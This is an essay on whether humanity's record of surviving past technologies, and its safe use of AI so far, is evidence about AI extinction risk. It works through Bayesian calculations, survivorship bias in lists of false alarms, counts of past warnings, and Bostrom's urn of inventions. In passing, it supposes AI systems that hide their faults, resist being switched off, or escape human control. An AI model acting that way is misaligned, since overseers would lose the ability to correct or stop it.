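# Whether surviving past technologies is evidence about the risk of AI catastrophe

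## The two survival arguments and how to test them

Some people think artificial intelligence (AI) could end human civilization, as others have thought of nuclear weapons and engineered disease. Experts disagree about the risk from AI. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post that he put the chance of AI killing every human within the next decade above 10%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reproduced the post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, which argues that nobody need worry about extinction by 2030. Three weeks later, Emily Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun does not worry about extinction at all. LeCun is a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI and was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta.

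Nobody can settle the dispute by counting earlier AI catastrophes, because there have been none. Two popular arguments for thinking the danger small start from exactly that kind of absence. Both appeal to a survival record, the fact that humanity has lived through every technology so far, or every AI system so far. The first argument runs:

1. No earlier technology has caused human extinction.
2. AI is a technology.
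3. Therefore, AI will probably not cause human extinction.

The second sets other technologies aside:

1. People have used AI on a large scale for years.
2. No catastrophe has come of it.
3. Therefore, AI is probably not very dangerous.

Neither argument is deductively valid, and its proponents need not claim otherwise, since the word "probably" marks an inductive step. Each depends mostly on an unstated premise. The first works only if AI resembles earlier technologies in whatever kept them from killing everyone. The second works only if a very dangerous AI would probably have caused a catastrophe by now. Someone could accept all the numbered premises and still deny both of these.

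### Who makes the arguments

A reader commenting on an essay by the political writer Richard Hanania put the first argument most simply: "there have been a lot of technologies and none have ever killed us all". Better-known authors usually put it less directly. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that "every new technology that matters" had set off a panic in which people believed it would destroy the world, society or both. He conceded that many technologies had led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. His main reason for dismissing the risk of extinction is that AI is not alive and has no goals of its own, a claim that does not depend on history. He uses the record of past panics to help explain why people fear something he thinks is harmless.

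LeCun relied more on history. In a public debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and the physicist Max Tegmark supported it. The audience swung 3% towards the opponents, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). Bengio argued that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same of computers fifty years earlier, and he listed older scares, including the one over the printing press. In an interview that Rudyard Griffiths (2023) recorded before the debate, he put the argument in engineering terms, saying that "making AI systems safe is similar to making turbojets safe".

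The turbojet comparison is a more careful argument than the reader's comment. LeCun said that engineers had spent enormous resources on making jet engines reliable, not that the engines were harmless by nature, and he expected the same effort for AI. He also told Griffiths that nobody had yet invented the architecture for human-level AI, and that chatbots like ChatGPT would be "intrinsically unsafe" if anyone could scale them up to that level, which he doubted. He could therefore hardly have made the second argument in 2023, because the good behaviour of existing chatbots gave him little evidence about machines of a kind that nobody had built.

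In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) bases a version of the argument on failed forecasts of war. A British prime minister warned after the First World War that the next one would wipe out European civilization, and in 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* makes a weaker claim, that the seventy years since the mathematician John von Neumann warned of technology's destructive power show that advanced technology does not inevitably bring catastrophe. That is beyond dispute, and Hubinger does not think catastrophe is inevitable either, but the first argument depends on a much stronger claim.

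Recent examples of the second argument tend to start from a failed forecast. In *The death of humanity* (2026), Stephen Messer, who co-founded an AI company, writes that the predicted unemployment has not come, thirteen years into the AI revolution and three years into mass use of language models: "The jobs did not go away." In his account, the same people began warning of extinction once their prediction about jobs had stopped convincing anyone. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a related case in an August 2025 post, reproduced in *David Sacks is correct* (2025) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote, using a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He said they had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave all rivals behind, but the leading models were close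 together and kept overtaking one another. Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* approvingly quotes Casey Mock, who makes the broader charge that such forecasts are "nearly without exception, wrong".

None of these authors states the second argument in full. Messer's evidence is about jobs and Sacks's is about the pace of progress, and both leave the reader to draw the conclusion about human survival.

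### How much a safe record is worth

Probability theory shows exactly how much a safe record should change someone's beliefs. Suppose there are two hypotheses about an imaginary machine. One is that it is harmless, so each trial has a 0% chance of ending in catastrophe. The other is that each trial has a 2% chance. A hypothesis's prior is the probability someone gives it before seeing a piece of evidence, and its posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. In this example, each hypothesis has a prior of 50%, and three trials pass safely.

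If the machine is harmless, three safe trials were certain. If it is dangerous, their probability was 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.941. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on its rival. Here it is about 1.06. Bayes' rule then says:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Even odds become odds of 1.06 to 1, which is 51.5% for the harmless hypothesis and 48.5% for the dangerous one. The chance that the fourth trial ends in catastrophe has gone from 1% to 0.97%. Three safe trials are evidence of safety, then, but there is very little of it. Longer runs do better:

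| Safe trials in a row | Probability of the run if the danger is 2% per trial | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.941 | 1.06 | 51.5% |
| 10 | 0.817 | 1.22 | 55.0% |
| 35 | 0.493 | 2.03 | 67.0% |
| 100 | 0.133 | 7.5 | 88.3% |
| 228 | 0.010 | 100 | 99.0% |

The strength of the evidence from a run of survivals depends on the danger in each trial as well as the number of trials. Another comment under Hanania's essay describes a gun that fires whenever a coin lands heads. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be fair or to never land heads. Three tails in a row then raise the probability of the harmless coin from 50% to 89%. The number of trials is the same as before, but the danger in each one, if the coin is fair, is 50% instead of 2%.

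The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time or use, given that none has happened yet. Exposure is the amount of time or use over which a catastrophe could have happened, weighted by how dangerous it was. With hazard rate *h* and *n* equal trials, the probability of getting through without a catastrophe is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and while *h* × *n* is small, the likelihood ratio in favour of "harmless" is about 1 + *hn*. Because exposure is weighted by danger, a million hours in which a machine stays unplugged add nothing to *n*, since it will harm nobody in that time whether it is harmless or deadly.

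Hubinger's figure, a 10% chance of extinction over a decade, gives a more realistic case. Spread evenly, it is a hazard rate of about 1% a year. If the decade passes safely, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.9, or 1.11, in favor of no danger. Someone who began undecided between the two hypotheses would end at 52.6% for no danger and 47.4% for Hubinger's. Mueller jokes that if humanity is still here in ten years, alarmists will be free to proclaim that they were "90 percent right". He has a point, since a forecaster who names a low probability runs little risk of embarrassment, but a safe decade would still be only weak evidence against the forecast. If Morgenthau's words meant a 95% chance of nuclear war by now, the peace was twenty times as probable under no danger as under his hypothesis, so survival is strong evidence against his forecast.

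Priors also explain why people can agree about the record and still disagree about AI. Someone who starts at 1% for the dangerous hypothesis will be at 0.94% after the three safe trials, and someone who starts at 90% will be at 89.4%. Evidence this weak could not bring LeCun and Hubinger to agree, whatever the reason they disagree.

A survival record is evidence that AI is safe only to the extent that the record is more probable if AI is safe than if AI is dangerous. If it is equally probable in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record is not evidence either way, however long it is.

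Messer reports that unemployment in the United States stayed between 4.3% and 4.5% through 2025 and most of 2026. Such stable unemployment is more probable if AI destroys jobs slowly or not at all than if it destroys them fast, so it is evidence about job losses. But an AI that will escape human control in some later year need not raise unemployment in 2025 or 2026, so the likelihood ratio for that hypothesis is near 1. The failed job forecasts may still be a reason to trust the forecasters less, which matters to anyone whose prior rested on their warnings.

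Sacks's argument is stronger because his hypothesis has consequences that people could check. Close competition among the leading models is less likely if one of them has already taken off than if none has. But it is also roughly what anyone would expect if a take-off were still to come. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) noted that Sacks himself acknowledged "this could change".

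The same rule applies to believers in AI catastrophe. Andreessen complains that they never say what would falsify their view. They can answer that a clean record is what one should expect before sufficiently powerful systems exist. But if they give that answer, they accept a ratio of 1, so they can't cite the record as support either. They must then argue for the danger on other grounds, such as reasoning about what a more capable system would do.

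### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophe here means an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes control from it. Extinction is the extreme case. Participants in the debate often switch between these meanings without saying so. In the interviews before the Toronto debate, Griffiths described an existential risk as the end of human civilization or a setback from which it could never recover. Mitchell described it as something that would kill all of humanity. Tegmark included a future in which nobody attacks anyone, but people lose control of what happens because companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI outcompete those that keep humans in charge.

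The choice of threshold matters because these events would leave different records. Nobody can find a human extinction in humanity's own past, so the first premise of the first argument is true for everyone who can consider it. A mass death would leave survivors, graves and documents, so people who look for one and find none have learned something. Permanent loss of control is the hardest of the three to interpret. People could live through it, but if it came by Tegmark's route, it would have no date and they might not agree that it had happened. The lack of any recognized case is therefore weaker evidence than the lack of a mass death.

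Anyone arguing from the record therefore has to use the same threshold of harm in the premise and the conclusion. The fact that no technology has caused extinction does not show that AI is safe, because AI could do serious harm without causing extinction. Marcus, for example, thinks extinction by 2030 is a fantasy, but in the same essay he holds that AI is already causing harm and carries many real risks. Lowering the threshold makes the record more informative, because it brings in more events that people could have observed. But at some point the threshold is low enough that some past technologies have crossed it, as Andreessen's concession about bad outcomes already implies.

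A survival record can mislead in several ways, most of which bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1 than it first appears. People who collect false alarms may leave out the alarms that proved right. Most past inventions may have been incapable of killing everyone, in which case surviving them involved hardly any exposure to that risk. Humanity may have survived the others by luck, or because governments and engineers worked to contain the danger, and neither is sure to be repeated with AI. If a technology had caused extinction, nobody would be left to record it. AI may not be comparable to jet engines and printing presses, although some scholars defend treating it as a normal technology. Recent AI systems may have been too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever their builders did. Their near-misses, which one or two further failures would have turned into catastrophes, may have gone unreported.

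## How examples of false alarms are chosen

Many people who doubt that AI is dangerous argue from failed warnings. People once feared writing, printing, trains and coffee, and nothing terrible happened, so the fear of AI is probably mistaken too. Written out, this argument from overestimation runs:

1. People usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. Therefore, people are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

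The list of old scares that LeCun gave in Toronto was an argument of this kind. It included Socrates, who opposed writing because he thought people would lose their memory, and the Catholic Church, which feared that printing would make it lose control of dogma. Kitson (2026) went further in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, written for the Irish site TechCentral, and claimed that any new technology brings an overblown "existential panic". Schlott (2026) likewise found history reassuring about AI in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute.

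### Choosing cases by their outcome

Every item on LeCun's list is something that people already regard as safe. Survivorship bias is the error of treating cases that passed a filter as typical of all cases, and here the filter is the outcome. Someone compiling false alarms finds an old warning, checks what happened next, and keeps the warning only if nothing bad happened. Correct warnings, such as those that airships were too dangerous for mass transport or that a food additive caused cancer, can't appear on the list.

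The list therefore supports the much weaker premise that people overestimated the dangers of technologies that turned out to be safe. This premise applies to AI only if AI will turn out to be safe, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

LeCun referred his audience to Pessimists Archive, a website of newspaper clippings about old fears. Its makers describe it as an archive of "technophobia and moral panics" and call looking back at such fears the best antidote to new ones. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in an endorsement on the Pessimists Archive newsletter, praised the site for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations". Collecting such alarms is a reasonable way to study how groundless fears arise, but the collection can't show how often fears are groundless, because it leaves out alarms over harmful innovations.

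Suppose that either 90% or 50% of all warnings about technology are false. If someone draws five warnings at random, the probability that all five are false is 0.59 on the first hypothesis and 0.03 on the second, a likelihood ratio of about 19. But someone who goes looking for five false alarms will find them on either hypothesis, so the ratio is 1 and the five examples are not evidence for either one.

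A defender can reply, as LeCun did with turbojets, that engineers made these technologies safe. Early engines caught fire, and engineers added firewalls and fire suppression until fires became rare.

That reply is inconsistent with the first premise, since people were right to fear engine fires. It also adds the premise that AI's first serious failures will be visible and will leave people able to correct the design. An engine fire might at worst burn down a city, and the survivors could rebuild. The people most worried about AI expect a system that hides its faults, or one too powerful for anyone to switch off. A list of technologies whose failures people survived can't settle whether that expectation is right.

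### Other readings of the coffee argument

LeCun has also compared fear of AI to fear of coffee. The blogger Scott Alexander looked for a reading that would make this comparison a good argument, and wasn't sure he had found one. He considered that the point might be that most technologies don't go wrong, but people make the same argument from failed predictions of global cooling and overpopulation, which are not technologies. Another reading was that prophecies of doom never come true, but he thought plenty of prophecies of mass death had, such as those about the Second World War and AIDS.

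Alexander also considered that the coffee scare might only be meant to show that warnings can be wrong. That would refute someone who was absolutely certain of catastrophe, but few people are. Or it might remind readers of other false panics they have heard of. Anyone defending the argument would then have to show that false panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander could easily name neglected dangers, including tobacco and leaded gasoline.

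It is more promising to read the coffee example as one small piece of evidence among many. Alexander compared it to the claim that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If a hundred factors matter as much as tanks, and the speaker searched them for one that favors Russia, listeners learn only that at least one does. If the speaker came across tanks without looking for a Russian advantage, listeners learn slightly more. People who cite coffee have nearly always searched for an example that supports their case.

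Alexander then admitted that his own side argues in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had liked this story as a caution against being too sure that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is impossible. But it has the same form as LeCun's coffee argument, which is that people were wrong about one thing and so may be wrong about another. Either argument can move someone away from complete certainty, but no further.

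### What people actually feared

Several of the standard examples are not clear false alarms. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did organize in them before the English and French revolutions. Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on whether the warning was that coffee houses would lead to rebellion or that they would lead to ruin. algon33, a pseudonymous essayist, adds that machines did put textile workers out of work and that books did make people worse at reciting epics from memory. The people who gave these warnings exaggerated the damage and missed the benefits, which algon33 thinks outweighed the harm.

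*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that a long run of failed predictions of mental decline, beginning with Plato's, should lower the prior for any new one without proving it false. That is the right way to use a base rate, but the base rate is reliable only if the past predictions were judged correctly. If algon33 is right about memory, Plato's warning was partly correct.

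Other examples are false alarms about dangers smaller than the end of the world. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting and speed of trains injured the brain and drove passengers mad, and by-laws required "insane persons" to travel in a separate carriage. Electricity frightened New Yorkers because overhead wires were killing people. After the lineman John Feeks died in the wires in front of a crowd, residents demanded that the companies move the wires underground. There is no sign that any credible expert thought either technology would destroy humanity.

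In his April 2026 Palladium essay, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor looked for popular fears that technology would destroy civilization and found none before the end of the First World War. The nearest earlier case was the worry that coal would run out, which hardly spread beyond intellectuals. Landau-Taylor thinks people are much too ready to believe in technological doom, so he had no reason to play down the older fears. If he is right, an "existential panic" came with only a handful of technologies in the past hundred years or so, contrary to Kitson's claim that one came with every new technology.

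### Counting hits as well as misses

An unbiased test would start with a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, define in advance what counts as coming true, and count the warnings that came true as well as those that didn't. The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case studies, covering leaded gasoline, tobacco smoke, mercury and asbestos among others. In most of them, early warnings existed and nobody acted. Because these volumes favor warnings that proved right, they can't show how often warnings are right, and neither can Pessimists Archive, which favors those that proved wrong.

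Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to a fair test. He took his cases from a collection of public controversies that Edward Lawless published in 1977. He planned to judge each old warning again with decades of hindsight and then look for what distinguished the true ones, according to the grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the resulting book, Mazur found that 18 of 31 warnings were valid and 13 were not. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* lists asbestos, thalidomide, MSG and the sweeteners called cyclamates among the topics.

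Eighteen out of 31 is 58%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%, even if Lawless's collection was a fair sample. It probably wasn't quite fair, because it covers only warnings that grew into public controversies, and by 1977 the outcome of some was already plain. Still, the 58% figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that warnings about technology are nearly always wrong.

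Mazur also found that a warning was more likely to be true if it came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution rather than from a government agent or an advocacy group. Warnings that appeared in isolation were more likely to be true than those that arrived amid other scares. Hype made no difference, so the volume of alarm about AI is a poor guide to whether the warnings are true. These patterns are only tendencies, and DDT is an exception. Rachel Carson warned about the pesticide as a writer outside any research institution, to a public that had just been through several other scares, and the European Environment Agency now counts it among the neglected warnings.

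Other counts have reached very different results. Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, collected 71 proposed analogies to the alarm over climate change, kept the 26 that met his criteria, and judged that none of those forecasts had been accurate. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who knew two of the cases well, found an error in one of them. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, reported that Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong had scored the warning about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, as wrong in direction, as though breathing it saved lives. Most experts think radon causes thousands of extra cancers a year in the United States. Because the count found no accurate forecasts, an error like this matters more than it would if the count had found some.

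In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that other writers had cited as false alarms. They judged that about a third were real risks and that scientists had not settled another third. Only four met their definition of a false positive, including the sweetener saccharin and the American swine flu scare of 1976.

Those four make false alarms look rarer than they are. The definition required regulators to have acted on the warning, so it left out the claims that coffee caused pancreatic cancer and that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine caused autism. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the criteria in an earlier paper on the same 88 cases labeled many uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He has a point, but the compilers would still have counted unsettled questions as false alarms even if every case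 in the "real" third were doubtful.

### Warnings that everyone would die

Nearly all of these cases concern ordinary harm, such as cancers, birth defects or a lost harvest. Gelman thought an analyst might still learn something about a large risk from a record of small, limited ones, if the extrapolation was made explicit. None of these studies extrapolated to extinction, and no comparable count of extinction warnings exists.

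Will Petillo informally scored past doomsday warnings in *Memetic Judo #1*, an online essay. He excluded religious prophecies and considered only warnings that many relevant experts had supported. He scored overpopulation as false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people had averted or reduced by acting. He worked from memory and admitted that the scoring was subjective. Landau-Taylor counts nuclear war and climate change as failed prophecies because he thinks neither was going to destroy civilization. The two tallies differ because Petillo and Landau-Taylor disagree about how dangerous nuclear weapons and warming are, so neither tally can settle that disagreement.

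Some extinction warnings were certainly false. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Specialists in the relevant physics agreed that it was safe. AI researchers have no such agreement about AI, and some of the best known of them warn of extinction.

Nanotechnology is a better precedent for the skeptics. Around 2005, a group of technologists warned of arms races and runaway self-replicating machines, and expected the technology within about ten years. They were badly wrong about the date, which is a reason to distrust confident dates for other technologies. But the technology still does not exist, so nobody knows whether it would be dangerous.

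Kitson gives the example of newspapers in the 1940s that called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that the monster might one day be in control. This was an early warning about AI, so counting it as a false alarm assumes that AI will turn out to be safe.

### A bias toward pessimism

Landau-Taylor makes the best case that people are biased toward believing in doom. Since the First World War, he writes, the public has feared destruction by bombing, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI. When one mechanism lost credibility, people often kept the conclusion and found another mechanism, replacing fallout with nuclear winter and pollution with warming. He thinks activists and journalists drop the conditions that careful experts usually attach to their scenarios, and that the public loses interest after twenty or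 thirty years. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* suggests a commercial motive, since frightening stories attract larger audiences than happy ones.

Some biases also lead people to underestimate risk. After people stop the regular small floods, they tend to build on the flood plain as if no larger flood could come. Hansen and Tickner describe companies that recruited reputable scientists to cast doubt on evidence against their products. Even if the pessimistic bias is stronger, it matters exactly what that bias discredits.

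Imagine that someone would give a new technology a 5% chance of being dangerous before hearing any warnings, and that 90% of dangerous technologies attract a warning. The effect of a warning depends on how many harmless technologies attract one as well:

| Harmless technologies that attract a warning | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Probability of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 32% |
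| 50% | 1.8 | 8.7% |
| 80% | 1.125 | 5.6% |
| 90% | 1 | 5% |

If people warn about every technology, a warning is no evidence of danger, and the probability goes back to 5%. It falls below 5% only if harmless technologies attract warnings more often than dangerous ones, so a bias toward pessimism alone can't make a warning evidence of safety. Someone who based the 5% on trust in earlier warnings should lower that figure too, but someone who based it on an examination of how AI systems work has no such reason to. Landau-Taylor accepts much of this, since he says each prediction must be judged on its technical merits, though he thinks current technology does not look especially close to destroying civilization.

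Who gives the warning also affects the ratio. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) points out that in an ordinary moral panic outsiders condemn a practice, whereas much of the alarm about AI comes from the chief executives, scientists and investors of the companies building it. Thomas Edison had an obvious motive when he campaigned against alternating current, which his competitor was selling. A company's warning about its own product would be more credible if it went against the company's interest, but the same paper notes that AI companies ask for enormous investment while they warn. If talk of danger helps them raise money, they might give the same warnings about a harmless product.

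The historian Rutger Bregman (2026) looks instead at the records of particular forecasters. *Yes, you should panic about AI* contrasts critics who kept saying that AI would stop improving with a small group of experts who, he says, have been right for ten years. Such a record is more relevant to AI than examples about trains or coffee, but it mostly concerns how fast AI would improve, and someone can be right about that and wrong about catastrophe. Bregman also chose his experts after seeing who had been right. To avoid the fault in LeCun's list, someone would have had to name the group ten years ago and then score all of its forecasts, including the failures.

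## The urn of inventions and what a run of harmless draws implies

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, so the survival record is a record of the balls drawn so far. White balls are beneficial, and gray ones are moderately harmful or bring a mixture of good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back after drawing it, because they can't un-invent anything.

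So far humanity has drawn many white balls, some gray ones and no black one. Bostrom writes that we "have just been lucky" and does not credit wisdom or careful policy.

His vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. He sets the threshold at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, so a black ball need not cause extinction. The words "by default" refer to a world organized much like today's, where states can't reliably stop every individual who breaks the law, no authority can make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. In such a world a technology could be black because it made mass killing easy for small groups, as nuclear weapons would have done if they had been easy to build. It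 could also give an advantage to whichever state attacked first, or give billions of people an incentive to do slightly harmful things that added up to ruin. Or it could have a hidden danger that its inventors set off by accident.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with his remark about luck, because if the urn never held a black ball, nobody needed luck to avoid drawing one. Perhaps he means that people kept drawing without knowing the colors, like someone who crosses a road blindfolded and arrives unhurt. An onlooker might call that person lucky even if the road was empty. But the fact that nobody has drawn a black ball does not show that the urn contained any.

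Humanity's run of safe draws also depends on a narrow definition, under which a black ball has to destroy the civilization that invented it. European ships and weapons don't count, although they devastated the native peoples of the Americas and Australia. Neither does the superior technology of *Homo sapiens*, which Bostrom thinks probably helped drive the Neanderthals extinct.

### The rule of succession

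Suppose someone knows nothing about the urn except that the first *n* draws were safe. The rule of succession, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives the chance that the next draw will be different. Laplace began by treating every possible share of black balls, from none to all, as equally probable. It follows that every possible number of black balls in *n* draws is equally probable as well. There are *n* + 1 such numbers, from 0 to *n*, so the probability of a completely safe run is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability that *n* + *m* draws are all safe is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that *m* more draws will be safe after *n* safe ones:

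(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws is whatever remains:

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After *n* safe draws, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(*n* + 2), or 20% after three draws and 0.4% after 250. The imaginary machine described earlier had only a 0.97% chance of failing its fourth trial after passing three. Three safe results are the same evidence in both cases, so the difference comes from the priors. Laplace's starting assumption implies a 50% chance that the first ball is black, whereas the machine began with a 1% chance of failure.

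These formulas hold even though people can't put balls back. If the urn holds *N* balls and every possible number of black ones is equally probable at the start, the chance that the next *m* draws are all safe is the same as it would be with replacement. The size of the urn affects the chance that no black ball is left, which is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1) after *n* safe draws. After 250 safe draws, that chance is 25% for an urn of a thousand balls and 0.025% for an urn of a million.

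### What counts as one draw

Applying the rule to the next hundred years looks easy until someone has to say what a draw is. Inventions do not come in standard sizes, so a modeler has to pick some stand-in for the amount of inventing, such as time, population or economic output. Four choices give these results:

| One draw is | Safe draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of at least one black ball |
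|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year since 1750 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| A billion dollars of world output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 90% |

The last row assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year. All four rows use the same safe history, and moving from one row to the next adds no information about the danger of any invention.

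The chance of drawing a black ball depends mainly on the ratio of future draws to past draws. If the next century will bring *r* times as many draws as the whole past, the chance of a black ball in that century is roughly *r*/(1 + *r*). For years since 1750, *r* is 0.4, and for output it is about 9.5. The size of the unit hardly matters once the numbers are large, so counting output in millions of dollars instead of billions would still give 90%.

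None of these figures is very reliable as a forecast, but the higher ones point to a real weakness in the survival record. If invention grows as fast as the economy, most inventions are still to come, and the safe run so far is short compared with the future it is used to predict. If each dollar buys fewer new ideas than it used to, the 90% is too high even if we accept the rule.

Counting inventions directly does not remove the problem. In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of Bostrom, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) starts from at least 100 million patents and 120 million scientific papers and puts the true number of inventions and ideas above 500 million. He supposes that if growth continues, people might produce 3 billion a year by 2200. After a billion safe draws, Laplace's rule would give a 75% chance of drawing a black ball in a single year at that rate. But as Tabarrok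 notes about a similar calculation, anyone who reached 2200 would have billions more safe draws to count.

### Allowing for an urn without black balls

Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the hypothesis that an endless urn contains no black balls, however long the safe run has been. The chance of drawing at least one black ball therefore always approaches 100% as the number of further draws grows. Anyone who uses the rule to argue that technology will eventually destroy civilization has assumed the conclusion.

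Statisticians have long complained about this feature. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who imagined that 100 instances of something had all been alike and 1,000 more remained. The rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being the same, which De Morgan found "at variance with all our notions". The statistician Harold Jeffreys later remarked that it matched nobody's beliefs.

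The remedy is to give the general law its own share of the prior probability. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) credits this idea to Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch, and identifies an early worked version in a 1932 paper by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), when the number of balls is limited, Jeffreys also set aside extra prior probability for the two extremes, in which all the balls are alike.

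Applied to inventions, the remedy gives "there is no black ball" a prior of 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over every possible share of black balls, as Laplace did. A safe run of *n* draws is certain on the first hypothesis and has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1) on the second, so the likelihood ratio is *n* + 1. After 250 safe draws, the probability that there is no black ball has risen to 251/252, or 99.6%. For there to be a black ball in the next hundred draws, the urn must contain some and people must then draw one:

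1/252 × 100/351 ≈ 0.1%

The 28% has become about one chance in 900, with no change in the record or in the unit of a draw.

This result strongly favors defenders of the survival record, but it depends on Laplace's prior. That prior puts half its weight on urns in which most of the balls are black, and 99% on urns in which more than one ball in a hundred is black. Two hundred and fifty safe draws are excellent evidence against such urns, but people who worry about technology don't believe in them either. They think that nearly all inventions are harmless and that a rare one might be fatal.

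Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general formula that can represent this view. It replaces Laplace's even spread with one that leans towards safe urns, to a degree set by a number *α*. The average share of black balls is then 1/(*α* + 1) at the start, and the likelihood ratio in favor of "no black ball" is *n*/*α* + 1. With even odds at the start and 250 safe draws, the results for *α* = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are:

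| Average share of black balls expected if there are any | Likelihood ratio for "no black ball" | Posterior for "no black ball" | Chance of a black ball in the next 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 251 | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| 9% | 26 | 96.3% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 3.5 | 77.8% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.25 | 55.6% | 3.3% |

The whole run of harmless draws since 1750 is only slight evidence against the view that one ball in a thousand is black. The last column falls again in the bottom row because black balls that rare are hard to rule out but also unlikely to come up within a hundred draws.

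Haldane's even odds also make the unit of a draw matter in a new way. If a draw is one year of one person's life, the chance of a black ball in the next century is 62% under Laplace's rule but about one in a trillion under Haldane's. The second figure is so low because dividing the same history into smaller units makes the rival hypothesis absurd. That hypothesis now implies that about half of all person-years should bring a catastrophe, so rejecting it does not prove that technology is safe.

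### Arguing for a prior

Haldane had a good reason for the prior in his own example, the plant *Primula sinensis*. As Etz and Wagenmakers explain, the plant has twelve pairs of chromosomes of similar size, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in eleven cases out of twelve. Genes on different chromosomes recombine at a rate of exactly 50%. Because Haldane knew the number of chromosomes, he could put 11/12 of his prior on that exact value. Data could also correct the prior. In his example, 160 of 400 seedlings showed recombination, which lowered the probability of separate chromosomes from 92% to 2.8%.

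Nobody knows a comparable fact about technology. De Morgan thought a few instances could support a general law if people already had reason to believe some uniform law was at work. For inventions, the law would have to explain why none of them can destroy civilization. Tabarrok gives an example of a possible law, that any technology powerful and cheap enough to destroy a civilization could also make one far more resilient. He does not claim this is true, and says nobody has confirmed any theory of the kind.

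Those who favor a high prior for "no black ball" can rightly say that a prior of zero is dogmatic. Their opponents can reply that "no black ball" covers every invention anyone will ever make, including those nobody has yet imagined. Bostrom's thought experiments support this reply because they describe technologies that resemble real ones except for some detail of physics or economics that makes them ruinous. Without a law that rules out such details, it is hard to see why every future invention would lack them.

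The disagreement over this prior may matter less than it seems. Someone who initially gives "no black ball" only a 1% chance, and otherwise follows Laplace, would raise that to 72% after 250 safe draws and put the chance of a black ball in the next hundred draws at 8%. But if they expected one ball in a thousand to be black if there are any, the 1% would rise only to 1.2%. How much the safe draws change someone's estimate therefore depends mostly on how common they think black balls would be if there were any.

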